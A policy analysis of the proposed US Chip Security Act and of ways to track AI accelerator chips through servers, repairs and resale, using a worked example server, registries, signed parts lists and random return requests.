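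The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. The vote was 42–0 according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. The latest published text is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered on 28 June as an addition to the annual defence bill.

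The Act is not yet law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence bill. His was the last approval the sponsors needed from congressional leaders. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of passing. The final text was due within days and may differ from the June version.

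The June text covers both chips and servers. It defines a "covered integrated circuit product" as an integrated circuit, computer or other product in class 3A090 or 4A090, or in one of the ".z" classes. The definition excludes central processors, network switch chips and anything not designed or marketed for data centres. S-100 is therefore covered, and so is M-5 if somebody removes it and sends it abroad on its own. Chips and servers are easy to confuse here too. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the original bill as covering "AI chips" in classes 3A090 and 4A090, although 4A090 is the class for computers and boards.

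The requirement would apply to exports from the United States, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. It should therefore cover servers shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia without a US export filing. It would apparently apply to hardware already abroad only when someone transfers that hardware again.

Commerce could choose among several kinds of "chip security mechanism", and not all of them involve the chip.

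| Mechanism in the June 2026 text | Would it check individual chips? |
|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site | Only if the inventory lists modules as well as servers |
| Periodic statements that all products are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity Commerce considers reliable | Depends on that company's own records |
| Timed replies to a trusted landmark server | Yes, because the keys are in the chips |
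| Anything else that gives Commerce significant confidence | Depends on the method |

In the second row, "attestation" is the bill's term for a statement from a company, not from a key inside a chip. A US-headquartered company would have to certify that it keeps continuous control over the hardware, including its repair and disposal. This option therefore seems to suit large American cloud companies with data centres abroad.

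Because a server is itself a product, an audit that found S-100 at the right address might satisfy the law even if four of its modules were missing. The definition of an audit or inventory doesn't require the auditor to look inside. Commerce could close this gap by requiring module serial numbers in its regulations, and it would probably need to for the law to cover chips in practice.

The June text has much longer deadlines than the original. If the Act became law in December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress by about July 2027, propose regulations by September and issue final ones by December. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also waive requirements under strict conditions, including a finding that they unduly burden American competitiveness. Before doing so, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed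 quantitative analysis.

### Arguments over the Act

Supporters see the Act as a condition for continuing to export chips. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said the United States needs confidence that its chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", as Faisal quotes her. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had also called for the government to explore location verification.

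The Act could also make some exports easier. It would require Commerce to tell Congress whether products with security mechanisms should be allowed into more countries. If they were, honest buyers would get easier access to those products in return for the checks.

The chip industry's main objection has been feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm this, according to Newsroom America. Two weeks later it began requiring some of its customers to use a tool that measures communication delay, so "infeasible" is now hard to defend for chips that are running and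 online. "Untested" is a fairer criticism, at least of how well the checks would withstand deliberate evasion.

The June text also allows audits where signal timing won't work, and it doesn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

Security is a more difficult issue. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that the same chips go to American government, military and business customers. An attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism could learn where those chips are or, in the worst case, disable them. The June text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a "kill switch", a geofence (which would stop a chip working outside a permitted area), or anything that meaningfully weakens a product's cybersecurity. This removes the most alarming version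 of the objection, but firmware that replies to outside servers still adds another place for bugs, and the risk will depend on how narrow NVIDIA makes that function.

According to Transformer, NVIDIA worries that foreign customers will stop trusting its products. After Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips in 2025, the company said they contained no kill switches or backdoors and argued against adding any. Delay-based checks require neither, and they don't expose the chip's data or exact location. But customers may not draw that distinction, and some might switch to Huawei if its chips become competitive. This objection is the hardest to test in advance because it depends on what buyers believe about the mechanism as well as on what it does.

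Other critics think the Act is too weak. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, reasonably points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice. An operator that knows the date can prepare for it, as the brokers in the Super Micro case allegedly did. Rehman also objects that Commerce could take about four years after enactment to require improved mechanisms, and that it is allowed but not required to keep a record of each product's location and user.

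The June text is weaker on one point than the March version, which Rehman criticises. The March version required the final regulations to include a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a product was still where it should be, whereas under the June text they "may" include one. Without that duty, a data centre's chips could stop responding and BIS might never know.

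## Records that tie each chip to its server

When a chip stops replying to location checks, an investigator needs to know which server it was in, where that server was and who had it. A build record shows only which server the chip was in on the day the server left the factory. A linked record could provide all three facts by connecting each chip to its module, the module to its baseboard, the baseboard to its server and the server to a site. Each connection would have a date, and somebody would add an entry whenever a part moved. Different companies already hold pieces of such a record but seldom combine them.

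### Sample entries for one server

The table shows some entries for S-100, whose baseboard has the serial number B-100. The dates and places are invented.

| Part | In or at | From | Until | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip U-5 | Module M-5 | 2 February | Present | NVIDIA |
| Module M-5 | Baseboard B-100 | 9 February | Present | NVIDIA |
| Baseboard B-100 | Server S-100 | 3 March | Present | Integrator |
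| Server S-100 | Factory in Taiwan | 3 March | 20 March | Integrator |
| Server S-100 | Warehouse in Singapore | 24 March | 14 April | Distributor |
| Server S-100 | Data centre in Kuala Lumpur | 16 April | Present | Buyer |

The other seven chips and modules need entries like the first two, which makes 20 in total. The gaps between dates are days in transit. A full record would also name the owner, who may not be the company that has the server.

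Recording a move of the whole server takes one new entry, because the links tie all eight chips to the server's location. The distributor can therefore report the arrival of S-100 without opening the crate or knowing any module numbers.

In September the fifth module fails and a technician replaces it.

| Part | In or at | From | Until | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module M-5 | Baseboard B-100 | 9 February | 10 September | Buyer |
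| Module M-9 | Baseboard B-100 | 10 September | Present | Buyer |
| Module M-5 | Repair centre | 15 September | 2 November | NVIDIA |
| Module M-5 | Baseboard B-260, in server S-260 | 20 November | Present | Another customer |

An investigator can now list the chips that were in S-100 on any date. To find U-5, they can follow it through M-5 and B-260 to S-260 and its current site. If M-5 turns up in a workshop in another country, the record gives its last known server and the company responsible for it.

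The record can also help distinguish a repair from a sale, which a build record can't do. If the buyer reports removing M-5 and no repair centre reports receiving it within a few weeks, somebody should ask where it went.

Integrators might object that build records contain trade secrets. The linked record doesn't need supplier names, prices or test results, but it does need customer names, which distributors often hide from their suppliers. A government agency could hold the full record and let each company see only its own entries, though companies would still have to trust the agency to keep the record confidential.

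### Signed parts lists from the factory

Some server makers already put a platform certificate inside the machine. This is a signed file that lists the computer's parts, usually by maker, model and serial number. It is tied to a security processor in that computer, so nobody can simply copy the file to another machine. The format comes from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body.

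In *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) tested such lists on laptops and servers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The factory makes the list, and the buyer checks it on delivery and can repeat the check while the machine is in use.

Dell's version for servers, Secured Component Verification, works as follows:

1. After assembly, the factory collects the identifiers of the server's parts. The server's management controller creates a pair of keys, and Dell signs a certificate that contains the list.
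2. On delivery, the customer runs a program that checks Dell's signature and challenges the controller to prove that it holds the matching private key.
3. The program reads the parts now in the server and compares them with the list. The result, as Dell describes it, is either a perfect match or a list of the parts that differ.

The check works offline. A dummy server and a working server with only a copied label would both fail it.

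The check is much less certain to detect a missing H100. Dell (2022) lists the parts covered by version 1.5: the main board, processors, memory, power supplies, drives, network cards, the management controller, the security processor and add-on cards for PCIe expansion slots. The list does not name GPUs. A GPU on an expansion card would presumably count as an add-on card, but the modules in S-100 plug into NVIDIA's baseboard. Dell does list a "baseboard", but this probably means the server's main board. A Dell guide that covers versions up to 1.7 has the same list. Dell has since released version 1.92 and later versions, which may cover more parts.

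Version 1.5 also covered only servers that Dell shipped directly to the customer. It did not support sales through resellers or the replacement of parts, the two situations that most damage the record for S-100. By default, it accepts parts that have changed places, although an optional setting checks their positions.

The tools from other companies in the NIST project have similar gaps. Diamond and colleagues list processors, memory, power supplies, drives and network devices among the parts that Intel's program reads, but they don't list accelerators. The omission may only reflect the hardware they had, since their servers were ordinary models from before the current demand for AI servers.

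Seagate supplied the project with hard drives that hold their own keys and can sign a challenge, while the other parts were only listed. Intel's program could check the server and its drives with a single command. Accelerator chips with attestation keys could sign challenges too. The factory would list the keys of the eight chips in S-100, and each chip would have to prove that it was still there. This would tie the chips to the server much more strongly than a list of serial numbers does, and most of the technology for it exists.

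The certificate format also allows for repairs. After an authorised change, a "delta" certificate can record the difference from the original, so the technician who installs M-9 could update the list without replacing it.

NIST designed its guide for buyers who worry about counterfeit or tampered parts, so it treats the buyer as honest. In an export investigation the buyer may be the suspect, and a delta certificate signed by the buyer alone proves only that the buyer wanted the list to change. The integrator or NVIDIA would need to sign it too. In Intel's system, manufacturers upload their lists to Intel, which signs them and offers them for download, so an investigator could get the original list from Intel without relying on the buyer.

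The buyer's own software may also need changes. The commercial asset-management program that Diamond and colleagues used could track computers but not the parts inside them, so they had to add a separate table of components and link each component to its computer. A data centre that wanted to follow M-5 would probably have to do the same.

### How medicines do it

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) compares its proposed chip-tracking system to those for pharmaceuticals. The comparison fits because medicines also travel inside larger containers. The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires each package of most prescription medicines to have its own serial number. Many manufacturers also record which packages they put in each case and which cases they put on each pallet. The trade calls the container the "parent" and its contents the "children".

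A wholesaler can then scan one code on a pallet and look up the serial numbers of thousands of packages without unwrapping the pallet. If a worker opens a case and takes out ten packages, the company has to unlink those ten from the case. Otherwise, the next buyer's records will include medicine the buyer never received.

S-100 could work the same way, with the server recorded as the parent of its baseboard and the baseboard as the parent of eight modules. The firm that packs a case of medicine makes the parent record because it is the last to see the contents. The integrator is the last to see a server's contents, so it would make the server's parent record.

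Server modules are harder to track than packages of medicine in two ways. Packages mostly come out of their cases, and the record ends when a pharmacy dispenses the medicine. Modules come out of servers and others go in, and a module may be used in several servers over its working life. A pharmacist can also read the number on a package in a second, but someone has to open a server to read the tag on M-5.

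### Proposals for a chip registry

A registry is a central list of chips and their holders. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald set out an early version in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. BIS would collect the first entries by making reports a condition of export licences that it would normally approve. It already requires reports after shipment for certain high-performance computers. Owners would then report any chip that was resold, lost or destroyed.

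Later proposals give the job to different companies. Sastry and colleagues suggest that chip producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer to a ledger, which officials could audit to find who was liable for a diversion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes the same approach and argues that these companies are fully capable of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would have owners or data-centre operators register their chips and where the chips are located, and estimates this could be ready in less than a year.

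All of these proposals would register the chip. The table shows how their reporting rules, and the optional record in the Chip Security Act, would apply to S-100.

| Reporting rule | Unit | Report when the integrator builds S-100 | Report when M-9 replaces M-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners report resale, destruction or loss | Chip | None until the integrator sells it | Apparently none, unless the exchange counts as a resale |
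| Producers, sellers and resellers report transfers | Chip | None until the integrator sells it | Only if sending a part for repair counts as a transfer |
| Owners or operators register chips and locations | Chip | None until a buyer registers the chips | Yes, if the rule covers repairs as well as sales |
| Commerce records each product's location and end user | Chip or computer | Depends on the regulations | Depends on the regulations |

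These rules track ownership or location, and assembling a server need not change either. The integrator owns the eight chips both before and after it builds S-100. It would have to report them when it sold the server, and would need a build record to do so if the report required chip identifiers. But if the rule accepted "one server with eight H100s", the reports would stop identifying individual chips at the first sale.

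A simple rule would fix this by requiring whoever first assembles a server to report which chips are inside, and whoever opens it later to report any change. The integrator could send the list from its test program, so the extra cost should be small for a company that already reads the chips' serial numbers.

The June text of the Chip Security Act would give Commerce the power to require this. Commerce could demand information from anyone involved in a product's design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security, among other activities. But the covered "product" can be a server, so a record with one line for S-100 might comply. The text also doesn't direct Commerce to apply the requirements to products inside the United States. If the integrator built S-100 there, the record might begin with the export of the finished server. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because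 it could help verify a future treaty on AI.

An earlier version of the bill, published by the House China Select Committee, combined security mechanisms with a duty for licence holders to tell BIS if they received credible information that a product was in the wrong place, had gone to another user or had been tampered with. That duty would be much less work than a registry, but it would produce no information about a chip until somebody noticed a problem.

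#### Where a registry would be weak

A registry can start with good data because few factories make advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts fewer than two dozen factories that could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, and rates a registry as feasible in the near term. But server assembly and resale involve many more firms, often outside the United States. Avellar and Grunewald want a registry to cover shipments between foreign countries, but they expect that some governments and re-exporters may not cooperate.

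The United States has some influence over foreign integrators because they need NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA could refuse to supply an integrator that didn't file its lists. The United States has much less influence over the fourth company in a chain of resellers, which may never have dealt with NVIDIA.

Companies can also file false entries. Requiring both sides to report a sale would catch a seller who invents a buyer, but not two companies that collude, so inspections and attestation would still be needed to check the entries. A registry gives sellers a reason to be truthful, because an owner who sells a chip without reporting it remains responsible for it on paper and has to explain where it went if BIS later asks for it.

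Older chips are another gap. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that a developer could exceed a limit on computing power without the regulator knowing by adding unregistered older hardware to registered chips. This matters more for estimating a country's total than for finding M-5.

Privacy is a reasonable concern if a registry includes individuals and small firms. Sastry and colleagues suggest limiting the registry to certain chips, or to large numbers of them. CNAS suggests exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips from inspections while such purchases remain a small part of the market. That would exempt the purchase of one server, so BIS would have to watch for buyers who split their orders. Registering large data centres poses little risk to personal privacy, but a list of their locations and capacity would be valuable to spies and competitors.

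### Asking for one chip back

In a random return request, BIS tests a registry by picking a serial number at random and telling the owner to send in that chip within, say, 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the owner send it by an established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there check the identifiers, look for tampering and return the chip. If the chip doesn't reach them, BIS investigates or visits the site.

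For S-100, the owner would send a module. BIS asked for M-5, so neither a count of eight GPUs nor M-9 would satisfy the request. The request also works for servers that are still in crates, which attestation checks can't reach. But an owner with 20 sealed crates and no module list might have to open ten or so to find M-5, so the owner needs the linked record almost as much as BIS does.

The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. This relies on CNAS's assumption that nobody could bring a chip back from China or Russia in time without great difficulty or a high risk of detection. The assumption is safer for large numbers of chips than for one small module. The courier's receipt helps because it shows where the package came from.

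#### How many requests, and at what cost

CNAS calculates the number of requests with this formula:

number of requests = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)

If 10,000 of 1 million exported chips were diverted, BIS would have to ask for 229 chips to have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the diverted ones. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 requests a year, which CNAS rounds to one for every 2,000 chips.

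CNAS estimates that a worldwide programme would cost about $10.9 million a year for 500 requests, or nearly $22,000 per request. Most of this would pay for 33 staff, including one in each of 30 offices. At 5,000 requests, the total would rise only to $11.8 million, or about $2,400 per request. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. On CNAS's assumptions, three offices would need six staff, costing $1.8 million a year.

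CNAS's other cost estimates may also be too low. It allows $50 to ship one GPU within a continent, which seems optimistic for urgent delivery of an item worth $30,000 or more. It also expects offices to check identifiers with a simple plug-in scanner. An H100 module needs a suitable baseboard to run, so an office would need more equipment to test the module's key as well as check its label. The owner of an NVL72 rack might have to send a whole tray, which holds four chips.

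The disruption to data centres should be modest. For every 2,000 chips, CNAS expected about 100 ordinary replacements and one return request a year. The Delta supercomputer's replacement rate was closer to nine per 2,000. At that rate, one request would add about 11% to the number of swaps rather than 1%, which is still manageable. BIS could also lend replacement chips, and CNAS's budget includes a stock of 100.

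#### Honest failures

Unrecorded repairs could be a bigger problem than the cost. Suppose 1% of a million registered chips are in the wrong country, as in CNAS's example. If BIS asked for 500 chips, it would expect five to be in the wrong country. If nobody had updated the registry for four years, about 1.8% of its entries would be wrong at the Delta replacement rate, so about nine of the 500 requests would be for modules that had been removed for repair. Repairs would then cause almost twice as many failed requests as diversion. If the entries were only a year old, repairs would cause about two failed requests.

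Each request would also create two swaps. A loaned module replaces M-5 in S-100, and M-5 later returns. If nobody recorded these swaps, the programme to test the registry would make the registry less accurate.

### Checking buyers or numbering parts

The false documents alleged in the Super Micro case suggest that checking buyers matters more than numbering parts, since a check before the sale can keep the chips from leaving. Avellar and Grunewald propose stricter checks in high-risk cases, with exporters collecting details of a customer's owners, executives and data centres and screening them against government lists.

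But buyer checks are also easy to evade. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that a smuggler can set up a shell company within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may take years to expose it. It cites a reported case in which a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to order 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

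In that case, a check of the buyer and a visit to the site could both have been accurate at the time. If the registry included the 2,400 chips and they were no more likely than others to be chosen, random requests at CNAS's rate would have had about a 70% chance of selecting at least one of them within a year. BIS could improve the odds by sending more requests to new or little-known buyers.

Avellar and Grunewald rate stricter buyer checks as moderately effective and return requests as highly effective, though no export authority has tried the requests yet. Buyer checks are probably the better first investment, because exporters already do a basic version of them and the checks can prevent a diversion. But the checks can't monitor chips after the sale, as Avellar and Grunewald note, so they do little about an honest-looking buyer who resells a year later. Numbered parts are useful in that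 case.

### Registering chips, modules or servers

A registry could list any of several kinds of unit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes a separate registry of data centres, with a possible threshold of one megawatt, or roughly 1,000 H100s. This registry would help inspectors choose sites to visit, but it wouldn't identify the hardware inside.

| Unit | Entries for S-100 | How to check an entry | If nobody reports the swap of M-5 |
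|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, by UUID or key | 8 | Run the server | One entry has the wrong server |
| Module, by serial number | 8 | Open the case or run the server | One entry has the wrong server |
| Server, by serial number | 1 | Read the label | The entry stays correct, but says nothing about M-5 |

A register of servers would be the easiest to start. A million chips in eight-chip servers would need only 125,000 entries, and many packing lists already include the servers' serial numbers. A register would have been enough for the rack in Shanghai, which was apparently still intact when Gigabyte traced it by its serial number. It would be little use for the servers that smugglers reportedly took apart for DeepSeek if the chassis stayed behind.

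Registering chips by their keys gives the strongest proof of identity, but the keys can be checked only while the chips are running. Sastry and colleagues consider adding a physical identifier to each chip during production, but say it is an open question how to do this cheaply without damaging the chip. The heatsink would also hide even a good marking.

The module is the best main unit to record for servers like S-100, because technicians replace whole modules and staff can read each module's serial number from a tag or in software. Each entry could include the chip's UUID or public key, for use when the server is running, and the serial number of the current server, for use when it isn't. For rack-scale systems, the equivalent unit would be the tray, and its entry would list its four chips.

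If BIS could require only one new report, it should ask integrators for the serial numbers of the modules in each server when they sell it. Later holders can report where S-100 is by reading its label, but they would have to open the server or switch it on to get the eight module numbers, and by then the original modules may be gone.
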